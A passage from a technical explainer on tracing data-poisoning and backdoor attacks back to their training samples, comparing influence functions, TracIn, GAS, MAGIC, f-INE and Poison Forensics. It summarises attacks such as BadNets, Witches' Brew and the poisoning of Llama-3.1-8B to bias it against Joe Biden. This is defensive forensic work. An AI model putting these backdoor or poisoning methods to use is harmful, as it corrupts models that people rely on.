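With ε = 0 this is ordinary training. With ε = −1/n, the extra term cancels z's share of the average, so z has no effect. An influence function takes the rate at which the weights move when ε is close to 0 and extends it in a straight line to −1/n. This gives

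R(z) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(x, ŷ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training samples, ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and ∇L(x, ŷ) is the gradient of the loss on the error event. Both gradients are taken at F's final weights. The ᵀ means we multiply matching entries and add the results. H is the Hessian, a square table of how fast each entry of the average training gradient changes as each weight changes, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The Hessian accounts for the other samples, because removing z won't move the weights far in a direction that would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data.

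We can check the approximation on a model with a single weight θ. Let each sample be a number a, with loss ½(θ − a)², so that the best θ is the average of the samples. For the samples 0, 0, 0 and 4, θ is 1. The gradient for the last sample is 1 − 4 = −3 and the second derivative H is 1, so the estimated change in θ from removing that sample is −3/4. The true change is −1, because the average falls to 0. With 999 zeros and one 4, the estimate is −0.003996 and the true change is −0.004. The linear approximation works well when the removed sample is a small part of the data.

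The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. This assumption fails for neural networks, because their loss has many low points and training usually stops before reaching any of them exactly. H is also hard to compute and store, since it has 100 trillion entries for a network with 10 million weights. Koh and Liang avoid writing H down by approximating H⁻¹∇L(x, ŷ) once for each error event. They then need only one gradient and one multiplication per training sample.

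Their estimates closely matched leave-one-out retraining for a linear classifier of handwritten digits. The results were worse on larger networks. In 2022, Shan and colleagues used influence functions to trace a BadNets backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model and got less than 69% precision and recall. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

The estimates may match retraining results poorly partly because they measure something slightly different. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) cites work by Bae and colleagues showing that practical influence calculations can track how the trained model would respond if it had to stay close to its current state, a restriction that doesn't apply when retraining from scratch.

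### Following the loss through training

TracIn, the method that Garima and colleagues proposed, looks at what happened during training instead of what would have happened without the sample. Whenever a training step uses z, TracIn records how much the loss on the error event falls:

TracIn(z) = Σ [L(x, ŷ, θₜ) − L(x, ŷ, θₜ₊₁)], over the steps t that use z

θₜ and θₜ₊₁ are the weights before and after step t. If each step uses one sample, the scores of all the samples add up to the total fall in the loss from the start of training to the end. Leave-one-out scores don't add up like this.

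Measuring the fall directly would require having the error event before training begins. But a training step moves the weights by −ηₜ∇L(z, θₜ), where ηₜ is the step size, so for small steps

TracIn(z) ≈ Σ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(x, ŷ, θₜ)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z also made the wrong label more likely for x. When each step uses a batch of b samples, the sum is divided by b. On a digit classifier, the approximation correlated at 0.978 with the actual change in loss at each step.

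This version still needs the weights from every step that used z. The checkpoint version, TracInCP, uses k saved copies of the model and scores every training sample at each of them:

TracInCP(z) = Σ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(x, ŷ, θᵢ), for i = 1 to k

Here θᵢ are the weights at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the step size around that time. Neither version needs H. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. Garima and colleagues found that a checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the full calculation than the last checkpoint did, because by the end the loss has flattened and its gradients are small.

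TracInCP handles the two identical pictures better. It gives them the same score, which can be high even if either copy alone would have been enough to cause the error. The step-by-step version may favour whichever copy came first, since the model can learn from that copy most of what it would have learned from the second. However, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that TracIn treats the training set as fixed, whereas earlier methods define influence by changing it. A high TracIn score therefore shows that z pushed F towards the error, but not that F would have avoided the error without z.

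Garima and colleagues tested TracInCP on CIFAR-10 after giving 10% of the training pictures wrong labels. They ranked the pictures by how much each influenced its own loss, and the top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled ones. Influence functions and one other method found less than half in the top 20% of their rankings. But randomly mislabelled pictures are outliers with large gradients, which makes them easier to spot than many planted samples.

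### Why planted samples score too low

All the gradient methods described above give low scores to samples the model has learned well, a weakness Hammoudeh and Lowd identified in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. For a classifier with two labels and cross-entropy loss, each sample's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the sample's label. If p is 60%, the factor is 0.4. If p is 99.9%, the factor is 0.001, so the sample's score is 400 times smaller, all else being equal.

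Planted samples often end up with a very high p because they share a simple feature, such as a trigger, that the network can learn quickly. Each one also makes the others easier to learn, so each looks unimportant, just as duplicates do.

To show how serious the problem is, Hammoudeh and Lowd designed a test that should have been easy. They added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane" to 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and airplanes. Networks trained without the zeros misclassified 47.5% of new zeros, close to chance. Networks trained with them classified every new zero as an airplane, so the 150 zeros, as a group, were clearly responsible for how the networks classified new ones.

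The researchers then trained 30 networks on the combined data, gave each a new zero, and ranked the training samples using influence functions, TracIn, TracInCP and representer points, which use only the last layer. None of the four methods consistently ranked handwritten zeros among the five most influential samples. Influence functions ranked frogs highest, although the network had classified the zero as an airplane.

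During most of training, the typical loss on the planted zeros was several orders of magnitude lower than on the CIFAR-10 pictures. Influence functions and representer points did worst because they use only the final weights, at which the planted zeros had almost no gradient. TracIn and TracInCP also use earlier points in training, when the zeros still had a high loss.

TracInCP also did better than TracIn, even though TracIn follows the training steps more closely. In the third pass through the data, the typical loss on the planted zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude, so TracIn gave much more credit to zeros that happened to come early in the pass. TracInCP avoids this effect of ordering by scoring every sample at the same checkpoints.

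### Comparing directions instead of sizes

Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Applied to TracInCP, this gives gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

GAS(z) = Σ (ηᵢ/b) · [∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(x, ŷ, θᵢ)] / [‖∇L(z, θᵢ)‖ ‖∇L(x, ŷ, θᵢ)‖]

The double bars stand for length, and b is again the batch size. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

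Here is an invented example with two weights, one checkpoint and ηᵢ/b set to 1. The gradient of the error event is (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Training sample | Gradient | Length | TracInCP | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, well learned | (0.08, 0.06) | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary, hard to learn | (12, −5) | 13 | 16 | 0.25 |

For the planted sample, TracInCP is 0.08 × 3 + 0.06 × 4 = 0.48, and GAS is 0.48 / (0.1 × 5) = 0.96. For the ordinary sample, TracInCP is 12 × 3 − 5 × 4 = 16, and GAS is 16 / (13 × 5) = 0.25. TracInCP ranks the ordinary sample far ahead because its gradient is much longer, while GAS ranks the planted sample first.

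In the handwritten-zeros test, dividing by length improved the area under the precision-recall curve for every method, by a factor of up to 25. GAS did best, and its five top-ranked samples were consistently handwritten zeros.

The drawback is that GAS no longer estimates R(z). A sample with a tiny gradient may have shaped F early in training, or it may never have mattered, and GAS at a single checkpoint does not distinguish these cases. It measures a kind of similarity based on whether two samples push the weights in the same direction. This is still closer to responsibility than CalTrain's distance is, because training changes the model through those pushes.

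The best evidence that the rankings reflect responsibility comes from an experiment without any attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd chose CIFAR-10 pictures that networks got wrong in 10% to 20% of training runs. For each picture, they removed the training samples a method ranked highest and trained 20 new models. The more often these models got the picture wrong, the better the method was at finding the samples that supported the right answer. Dividing by length matched or improved the results for every method and every amount of data removed.

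A variant, GAS-L, divides each layer's gradient by its own length. In one of the networks tested, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the weights but accounted for more than half of the length of the attack input's gradient, so plain GAS could miss evidence in the layers in between.

The main tests used four published attacks. In each test, the researchers gave the method one input that the attack had caused the model to mislabel, just as an investigator would have.

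| Attack | Planted samples | Result with GAS and GAS-L |
|---|---|---|
| A burst of noise makes a speech model hear the next digit | 300 recordings, 30 per digit | Nearly perfect ranking |
| A small pixel change or faint noise changes a picture's label | 150 of 10,000 pictures | Most planted samples found |
| Altered sentences change the verdict on a chosen phrase | 50, added to 67,349 sentences | Nearly perfect ranking |
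| Clean-label attack on one unmodified picture | 50 of 25,000 pictures | Most planted samples found |

GAS and GAS-L did much better than the four original methods on both image attacks. The original methods also did poorly on the sentence attack, where the model had 125 million weights. The same scores can help find attacked inputs that nobody has reported yet.

### Calculating the exact effect on one model

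Most of these tests measure whether a method puts planted samples near the top of a list. A stricter test checks whether the method can predict the result of retraining. Researchers remove a random 1% of the training set, train again, and record the new loss on a test input. They repeat this with many random selections and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. A correlation of 1 means the method ranked every outcome correctly, and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

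Older methods do badly on this test. On CIFAR-10, the best existing method Ilyas and Engstrom tried scored only 0.25, while their own method, MAGIC, scored 0.96. On a language model with about 2 billion weights, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing.

The improvement has two causes. First, MAGIC fixes the starting weights and the order of the samples, so it predicts how this particular model would have turned out with different data, which suits an audit of F. Second, it calculates the exact rate of change that influence functions only approximate. Starting from the error event, MAGIC works backwards through the training run. At each step, it calculates how the update would have changed if each sample had counted slightly more, and how much that change would still have mattered at the end of training. It then adds up these effects to give one number per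 sample.

Let wᵢ be how much sample i counts, with 1 for normal and 0 for absent, and let f be the final loss on the error event. For any group S of samples, the prediction is

R(S) ≈ −Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ, over the samples i in S

where ∂f/∂wᵢ is the rate at which f changes as sample i counts more. One backward pass gives the rates for all the samples, and on CIFAR-10 it took about 15 minutes, or three to five times as long as training. For a single error, the two methods that Ilyas and Engstrom compared it with took 20 to 100 times as long as training.

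MAGIC requires a smooth training recipe, meaning that doubling a small change in how much a sample counts should roughly double the effect. Many standard recipes are not smooth. Training normally for a few hundred steps and starting the analysis from there often solves the problem, but the analysis then leaves out whatever F learned in those steps. The investigator must also be able to reproduce the original run. Owners who want to use MAGIC after an error therefore need to plan for it before they train F.

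Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC again in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, using ten CIFAR-10 models trained with different seeds. The average correlation was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. On a small language model, it stayed above 0.99 in both cases. The straight-line approximation gets worse as more data is removed, but how quickly depends on the model.

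Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the computation needed to study many errors. MAGIC needs one backward pass for each error, so 500 errors at 15 minutes each would take more than five days. But one pass can also handle a weighted combination of errors. Their method, SPELL, chooses a limited number of combinations and uses the results to estimate each error's scores. With 100 backward passes for 500 test pictures, and an additional forward calculation for each, it reached a correlation of 0.45 with 1% removed. That is about half of MAGIC's accuracy, a large loss for an investigator who cares about one particular error.

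Engineers already use MAGIC for other purposes. *GUILD* (2026) uses it to estimate which demonstrations help a robot perform a task, so that people can collect more like them.

These results don't establish how well MAGIC would trace an attack, because both sets of tests removed samples at random, while an attacker's samples work together. In the example with two copies, the loss rises substantially only once both are gone, so slightly reducing the weight of either one would barely change it. Even though MAGIC calculates this rate of change exactly, it would give each copy a score of roughly 0.01 and predict that removing both would raise the loss by about 0.02, far below the true increase of 2.945.

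### When the score depends on the run

MAGIC holds the randomness in training fixed, but older scores can change considerably when someone repeats the training. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a digit classifier twice, changing only the order of two training pictures of the digit 1. One picture got a high influence score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. Scores from influence functions, TracIn and the newer TRAK all varied in this way across random orders. An investigator who uses one run could therefore blame a sample that would look harmless in another.

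*Distributional Training Data Attribution*, by Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), makes the randomness part of the definition. The influence of z is the difference between the range of results from many training runs with z and the range without it:

DistInf(z) = Δ(results with D, results with D∖z)

The investigator chooses Δ, the measure of difference. It can be the change in the average result, the change in the result's variance, or a distance that takes the whole distribution into account. This choice can change which training point appears most responsible. In a small regression example, removing one training point moved the average prediction most, but removing its neighbour changed the whole distribution most and made the predictions much more uncertain.

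The paper also helps explain why influence functions can work on neural networks. Under certain assumptions, they approximate the result of tracing a sample's effect through a long training run, even if the loss isn't bowl-shaped.

Both the fixed run and the range of runs are useful in an audit. Holding the run fixed can show whether a sample caused this error in F. Looking at many runs shows whether the sample would probably cause the error again, which matters more to an owner deciding whether to retrain with the same data. A sample might be decisive in F's run but irrelevant in nearly all others.

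Panda and colleagues turn the comparison between runs into a statistical test: given a result, how easily can someone tell whether a sample or group S was in the training data? If α is the rate of false alarms and β is the rate of misses, the influence is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If α and β are both 50%, the test is no better than guessing and μ is 0. If both are 16%, μ is about 2. Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so f-INE estimates it within one run. It repeatedly compares the gradient of the test input with the gradients of random batches, some of which include S and some of which don't.

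One test of f-INE used Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The training data combined LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions, with 50 planted instructions whose answers were subtly negative about Joe Biden. After training, the model chose negative answers about Biden more often. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the planted instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. Relative to their average, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less than LESS's scores across three training runs.

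That is a clear improvement, but it would be a weak basis for accusing anyone. The top 20% is about 200 instructions. If about 30 of them were planted, roughly six out of seven flagged instructions were harmless.

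## Finding the responsible group by clustering and unlearning

A ranking of individual samples doesn't show where to separate the planted samples from the rest, and samples that duplicate each other's effect can all rank low. Shan and colleagues avoided both problems in 2022 by searching for the whole responsible group at once. Their method, Poison Forensics, starts with the full training set, discards large blocks of samples that the error doesn't depend on, and identifies the remaining samples as the responsible group.

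### Why planted samples work as a group

When a network trains all its layers on 50,000 pictures, one planted picture rarely changes much, so the attacker needs many that push the weights in the same direction. *TraceGuard* (2026), which describes a method for filtering training data, divides their combined effect among the patterns that several planted samples share. A pattern's contribution depends on the fraction of planted samples that contain it and on how much those samples help the attack on average. An attacker who hides the samples by making them less alike therefore has to make each one more effective or accept a weaker attack.

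The shared patterns give an investigator something to look for, but there are still too many possible groups to test them all. Even an investigator who knew that exactly 75 of 50,000 pictures were planted would have about 10^243 groups to test. Poison Forensics tests only a few very large groups, chosen so that the planted samples are likely to stay together.

### The search step by step

Shan and colleagues don't assume that anyone has checked part of the training data, so their search covers all of it. An investigator who has trusted data T could start with U alone. The search then runs as follows:

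1. Calculate a gradient for every sample, which serves as its position on a map.
2. Split the samples into two clusters by position.
3. Adjust F so that it unlearns one of the clusters, and call the result F⁻.
4. Replay the error event by giving its input to F⁻.
5. If the loss on the wrong label has not risen, discard the cluster and return to step 2 with the remaining samples. Otherwise, test the other cluster.
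6. Stop when neither cluster can be discarded, and report the samples that are left.

The gradient in step 1 is

∇ℓ(F(x), NULL)

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and x is a training input. NULL is an artificial label that means "nothing learned" and gives every class the same probability, so 10% each on CIFAR-10. The gradient covers only the weights of the last layer. It describes how those weights would have to change for F to forget what it knows about x.

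Using NULL avoids the tiny gradients that make influence scores miss planted samples. With ten classes, it replaces the factor that shrinks those gradients, 1 − p, with p − 0.1. This new factor is 0.899 when F gives a sample's label a probability of 99.9%, so a planted sample that F has learned very well still has a large gradient. The other factor in the gradient is the sample's feature vector, so two samples have similar positions when F gives them the same label and detects similar things in them.

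Step 2 uses k-means clustering, which starts with two centres, assigns each sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats. To save time on large models, the researchers calculate the gradient for only a random 1% of the last layer's weights. In a test on ImageNet, using 0.1% or 5% instead changed precision and recall by at most 0.2 percentage points.

A cluster D₁ counts as innocent if

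ℓ(F(x), ŷ) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), ŷ)

where x is now the input from the error event and ŷ is the wrong label. Shan and colleagues' explanation in words has the direction reversed at one point: it requires that the model's confidence in the wrong label does not increase. The formula requires that this confidence does not fall, and their measurements agree with the formula.

For a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, the average loss on the wrong label was 0.09 before unlearning, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for that label. Unlearning an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (about 98%), and unlearning a poisoned one raised it to 6.91 (about 0.1%). The loss falls with the innocent cluster because ordinary pictures counteract the backdoor, so unlearning some of them gives the poisoned pictures more influence.

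Here is an invented search through 50,000 pictures, of which 5,000 are planted. The loss at the start is 0.09.

| Round | Pictures left | Cluster unlearned | Loss afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 24,000 ordinary | 0.05 | Discard |
| 2 | 26,000 | 15,000 ordinary | 0.04 | Discard |
| 3 | 11,000 | 6,000 ordinary | 0.07 | Discard |
| 4 | 5,000 | 2,500 planted | 0.60 | Keep |
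| 4 | 5,000 | The other 2,500 planted | 0.60 | Keep and stop |

The real searches were about as short. Tracing backdoors with changed labels took three or four rounds on average, with at most two unlearning tests per round. Tracing a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 took 10.7 rounds because its planted pictures lay in the gaps between clusters of ordinary ones.

### What unlearning changes

The obvious way to get F⁻ is to retrain without the cluster, but that would take a full training run for every test. Methods designed for privacy law can remove a person's data with a mathematical guarantee, but they are slow and get worse as the number of samples grows. Shan and colleagues wanted to remove tens of thousands of samples at a time and didn't need a guarantee, so they trained F a little further on a changed objective:

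min over θ: Σ ℓ(F(x), NULL) for samples in D₁ + Σ ℓ(F(x), y) for all other samples

The first sum trains the network to be undecided about the cluster, and the second preserves its predictions on the rest of the training data. The rest includes clusters that the search has already discarded, because every test starts again from the full training set.

The result isn't quite the model that training without D₁ would have produced. This difference matters in round 4 of the invented search. If engineers retrained without 2,500 of the planted pictures, the other 2,500 would keep the backdoor working, since 75 can be enough. The loss might hardly change, so half of the attacker's pictures could be mistaken for harmless ones.

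Unlearning gives a different outcome because half of the triggered pictures now carry the NULL label and half still carry the attacker's. A network that can't tell the two halves apart should assign the attacker's label a probability of about 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% = 55%, a loss of 0.60, so neither half passes the test. This shortcut therefore handles duplicates better than exact retraining does.

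The calculation is only a rough guide. It predicts that unlearning all the planted pictures would leave the wrong label with a probability of 10%, a loss of 2.30, but the measured loss was 6.91. The adjusted network evidently gave the wrong label less than an even share of the probability, probably because its output now depended mainly on the ordinary pictures, which kept their true labels.

The shortcut can also fail to rule out ordinary pictures that resemble the input. Training the network to make uncertain predictions on them might raise the loss, and the search would then keep them as possible causes of the error.

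The method also depends on unlearning removing the backdoor. If the backdoor still works afterward, the responsible cluster will appear unrelated to the error. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) found that gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the samples to be forgotten, worked well on backdoors in the vision-language model CLIP, contradicting a 2024 study by Pawelczyk and colleagues. Gradient ascent became less effective, however, when training went on too long.

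Those experiments tried to repair a model with known triggered examples. A search is less demanding, since the loss only has to move in the right direction. But an investigator should still retrain without the final group and replay the error event before relying on the result.

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) also combines clustering and unlearning, using clustering to pick out candidate samples and then unlearning to remove the backdoor from text models. The experiments measure only the combined result, not the precision or recall of the clustering, so they don't show how well the clustering would work for tracing.

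### The theorem behind the rule

Shan and colleagues support their rule with a theorem. Suppose a share α of the training data comes from a normal distribution and the rest from a poison distribution. Let F be the best possible model for this mixture, and F⁻ the best possible model for the mixture that remains after someone removes a cluster, in which the normal share is α⁻. Write N for a model's average loss on normal inputs and P for its average loss on attack inputs, measured against the attacker's label. Each model is the best one for its own mixture, so

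α N(F) + (1 − α) P(F) ≤ α N(F⁻) + (1 − α) P(F⁻)

α⁻ N(F⁻) + (1 − α⁻) P(F⁻) ≤ α⁻ N(F) + (1 − α⁻) P(F)

Multiplying the first line by α⁻ and the second by α, then adding them, cancels every N and leaves

(α − α⁻) [P(F) − P(F⁻)] ≥ 0

If the loss on attack inputs falls after the removal, the bracket is positive, so α⁻ can't be larger than α. The share of poison in the remaining data is then at least as high as before. In the hypothetical search, removing 24,000 ordinary pictures lowers the normal share from 90% to 21,000 / 26,000 ≈ 81%.

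This only partly supports the rule. If the loss stays the same, the bracket is zero and the theorem implies nothing about the shares, yet the rule still counts the cluster as innocent. The rule can also clear a cluster that contains planted samples. Suppose a cluster holds 19,000 ordinary pictures and 1,000 planted ones. Removing it lowers the normal share from 90% to 87%, so the theorem allows the loss to fall, and the search would then discard the 1,000 planted pictures.

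The method therefore relies on the clustering to keep planted samples out of the innocent clusters. Shan and colleagues report that the clusters they discarded always contained only ordinary data, but a small number of planted samples must have been in them. Recall was below 100%, and any planted sample missing from the final list must have been in a discarded cluster.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible model for the true distributions, which it never does with a finite training set. A second version allows for finite data, but it requires a convex (bowl-shaped) loss with a limited slope. Deep networks don't meet this condition, although a model that trains only its last layer has a convex loss. The second version also requires the change in loss to exceed a margin that depends on α and α⁻, which the investigator doesn't know. Both versions concern the average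 loss over many attack inputs, but an investigator may have only one.

The case for Poison Forensics therefore has to come from experiments.

### Results on nine combinations of attack and data

Shan and colleagues tested six attacks on five datasets, in nine combinations. For each combination, they traced 1,000 successful attack inputs one at a time. They used one graphics processor.

| Attack | Data | Planted share | Precision | Recall | Minutes per trace |
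|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNets | ImageNet | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan | VGGFace | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Physical backdoor | Wenger Face | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
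| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Malware backdoor | EMBER | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

The first four attacks change labels. Trojan is a version of BadNets with a trigger designed to affect the network more strongly, and the physical backdoor uses a real pair of glasses as its trigger. VGGFace has 2.6 million pictures of 2,622 people, and Wenger Face has 762 pictures of ten people.

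The other five rows are clean-label attacks. Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew both target a single unmodified picture. Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target's feature vector with those of the planted pictures, and Witches' Brew aligns the planted pictures' gradients with the target's. The malware backdoor makes a Windows malware classifier accept harmful programs.

At these levels of precision, the list contains few harmless samples. In the first row, the search found about 4,945 of the roughly 5,000 planted pictures and also flagged about 25 harmless ones. Influence functions did far worse on the same attack.

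However, the backdoors with changed labels were large, and an attacker who needs only 75 pictures has no reason to plant 5,000. The Bullseye Polytope results are more impressive in this respect, since 0.01% of CIFAR-10 is only five pictures.

Tracing is fast enough for an investigation. The slowest trace took about three and a half hours, and dividing the work among five machines cut that to 50 minutes. Clustering took most of the time, and the machines can do it in parallel.

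### Comparison with four defences

The researchers also turned four existing defences into tracing tools. Two target backdoors. Spectral Signature looks for unusual patterns in the feature vectors, while Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger from the model and then finds training samples that activate the network in a similar way. The table gives their precision and recall on five attacks. Poison Forensics scored at least 97% on both measures on every attack.

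| Attack | Spectral Signature | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% / 92.4% | 98.7% / 96.6% |
| BadNets, ImageNet | 96.0% / 93.7% | 91.1% / 97.2% |
| Trojan | 93.1% / 89.8% | 94.8% / 97.4% |
| Physical backdoor | 43.2% / 67.4% | 0% / 0% |
| Malware backdoor | 2.1% / 15.1% | 0% / 0% |

Both defences did well on simple triggers and failed on the others. Neural Cleanse found no trigger in the last two cases, so it could not be used to search the training data for one.

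For the attacks on single pictures, the researchers used two methods that flag outliers in feature space. Deep k-NN had 36% to 58% precision, and a distance-based method had 35% to 53%. With five planted pictures in 50,000, random guessing would have a precision of 0.01%, so Shan and colleagues are too harsh when they describe these results as similar to random guessing. The flagged pictures would still be poor grounds for an accusation, because around half or more of them were harmless.

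Poison Forensics uses the error event in every round, while the backdoor defences it was compared with were designed to work before anyone has seen an attack and did not use the event here. The gap in their results therefore reflects both the value of knowing the error and the quality of the search.

### The planted samples it missed

Recall was lowest for the attacks on single pictures and the physical backdoor. To find out why, Shan and colleagues repeated the physical backdoor attack without the planted pictures that the search had missed. The attack's success rate fell by 0.08 percentage points on average, compared with 1.02 points when they removed the same number of planted pictures at random.

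So the missed pictures had hardly helped the attack, perhaps because glasses in a real photograph make a less consistent trigger than a digital pattern. But this result is based on small numbers, since Wenger Face would have had about 76 planted pictures and the search missed about two of them per trace.

In a second experiment, the search also found a larger share of the planted pictures when the attack succeeded more often. The researchers varied how far the Bullseye Polytope attacker could alter each pixel. With the smallest limit, the attack succeeded 29% of the time and recall was 94.9%. With the largest, it succeeded 98% of the time and recall was 99.4%.

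So recall understates how well the search finds responsible samples. A planted picture with no effect is evidence of an attempted attack, but it isn't part of the cause of the error. An investigator who wants to know everything the attacker did will need another way to find these pictures.

### When two attacks are each enough

The rule in step 5 has a weakness if an error has two causes and either would be enough. Suppose group A teaches the model that a yellow square means "truck", group B teaches it that a red triangle means "truck", and the attack input contains both. With exact retraining, the losses might be:

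| Training data | Loss on "truck" |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.05 |
| Without A | 0.05 |
| Without B | 0.05 |
| Without A and B | 3.00 |

If A and B fall into different clusters, removing A leaves the error in place and the loss doesn't rise, so the search discards A. Every test starts from the full training set, so A is present again when the search tests B. The error remains, so the search discards B too and identifies neither attacker.

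An investigator could change the procedure so that discarded samples stay out of later tests. Removing B would then raise the loss to 3.00, and the search would identify only B as responsible. This result is better, but it still misses A.

Poison Forensics's unlearning method might prevent this, but it isn't guaranteed to. It trains the model to give no class a clear preference on pictures with a yellow square. The attack input contains one, so the loss might rise even though B is still there.

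Shan and colleagues tested a real version of this case as a possible way for attackers to avoid detection. They trained one model on two triggers with the same target label and put both triggers in the attack input. Precision and recall stayed above 98.4% for every attack they tested. The two groups of planted samples were in the same region of the map, so the search kept or discarded them together. The researchers attribute this to the map reflecting what a sample trains the model to do, since both groups trained it to give any input the same label.

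The experiment therefore avoided the problem in the table without solving it. Two backdoors that cause the same error must share a target label, which helps keep them in the same cluster, but other pairs of causes may be less alike. In the face recogniser that labelled Eleanor Tomlinson as A.J. Buckley, the suspected causes were planted pictures with a trigger and old labelling mistakes without one, and these could easily end up in different clusters.

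Clustering by purpose could also return poison that didn't cause the error. If an input contains only the yellow square, but someone else has separately planted red triangles with the same label, the search may return both groups. Shan and colleagues' experiment used only inputs with both triggers, so it doesn't test this.

Retraining helps with both problems. An investigator can keep discarded samples out of later tests, retrain without the group the search identified, and replay the error event. If the error is still there, the investigator can search the new model for another cause. If the list contains two distinct groups, retraining without each one in turn shows which affected the error.

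### What happened on unbalanced data

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures in every class, but few real datasets are so even. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, describes FLForensics, a method for tracing participants in federated learning. The paper includes a side experiment that tested several tracing methods on training data held in one place, with classes of very different sizes.

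They drew 20,431 pictures from CIFAR-10, added a trigger to 10% of them, and chose one of the larger classes as the target label. They then ran Poison Forensics, GAS and three versions of their own method. GAS only ranks samples, so they added a clustering step to decide which ones to flag. The precision figures below are calculated from their error rates.

| Method | Ordinary samples flagged | Planted samples missed | Precision |
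|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Forensics | 18.9% | 0% | 37% |
| GAS with added clustering | 19.1% | 0% | 37% |
| FLForensics, error event only | 19.4% | 0% | 36% |
| FLForensics, with a random comparison input | 0.8% | 0.5% | 93% |

Poison Forensics found all of the roughly 2,040 planted pictures, but it also flagged about 3,480 ordinary ones. Its precision was therefore 37%, far below the 99.5% on balanced CIFAR-10.

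This is probably because ordinary samples of a large class also push the model towards that class's label, for almost any input. They share some responsibility for the wrong label, so a method that uses only the error event has trouble separating them from the planted samples. The first three methods work differently but flagged almost the same share of ordinary samples, which suggests that they failed in the same way.

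FLForensics scores each sample twice to distinguish planted samples from ordinary samples of the target class. The first score measures how much the sample pushed the model towards the wrong label on the misclassified input. The second measures how much it pushed the model towards the same label on a random image. Ordinary samples of the target class score high on both, while planted samples score high only on the first. Using a real picture of the target class instead of a random image worked even better, flagging 0.2% of ordinary samples and missing no planted ones.

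This second score needs copies of the model saved during training, and developers don't always keep such records. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) makes this point about code-completion models and concludes that tracing methods based on stored gradients don't carry over to them. Poison Forensics needs only the final model, because it calculates its gradients after the error.

The re-test covers one attack on one dataset, and the researchers who ran it were promoting a rival method. The GAS result also depends on the clustering step they added, so it isn't a fair test of the GAS ranking. Even so, the failure has a plausible explanation, and the comparison input fixed it. An investigator with unbalanced data should not expect 99% precision from Poison Forensics, especially when the wrong label belongs to a large class.

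### A simpler clustering method for clean-label attacks

*PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues, 2026) proposed a search that takes much less computation and needs no gradients, unlearning or replay. It takes training pictures with the label that F wrongly gave the misclassified picture and splits their feature vectors into two clusters with k-means. The cluster whose centre is nearer to the misclassified picture's feature vector is supposed to contain the poison, since Bullseye Polytope places planted pictures close to the target.

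The researchers report 99% precision and 95% recall at their chosen settings, but several things make these figures hard to rely on:

- They tested one attack, one dataset and one network design, and did not run Poison Forensics for comparison.
- They planted 10% or 20% poison. Shan and colleagues used 0.01% for the same attack, and a cluster of thousands of pictures is much easier to find than five.
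- The equations blame the nearer cluster, while the published listing of the algorithm returns the farther one.
- The equations limit the search to the input's nearest neighbours, 25 of them in the headline result. If 10% of CIFAR-10 was planted, 25 pictures could not contain 95% of it. The listing clusters the whole class instead.
- The poisoned model was right on only 36.7% of clean test pictures. Bullseye Polytope targets a single picture and should barely affect the others, so the experiment may have involved a different kind of failure.

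The method also returns suspects when the training data is clean, because k-means always produces two clusters and one centre is always nearer. Poison Forensics has a useful check against this. It can end its first round without discarding either cluster, which its developers treat as a sign that poisoning did not cause the error. Abomakhleb and colleagues' method might still work as a quick first pass if an investigator then retrains the classifier without the suspects and replays the error event.

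## Telling planted errors from other errors

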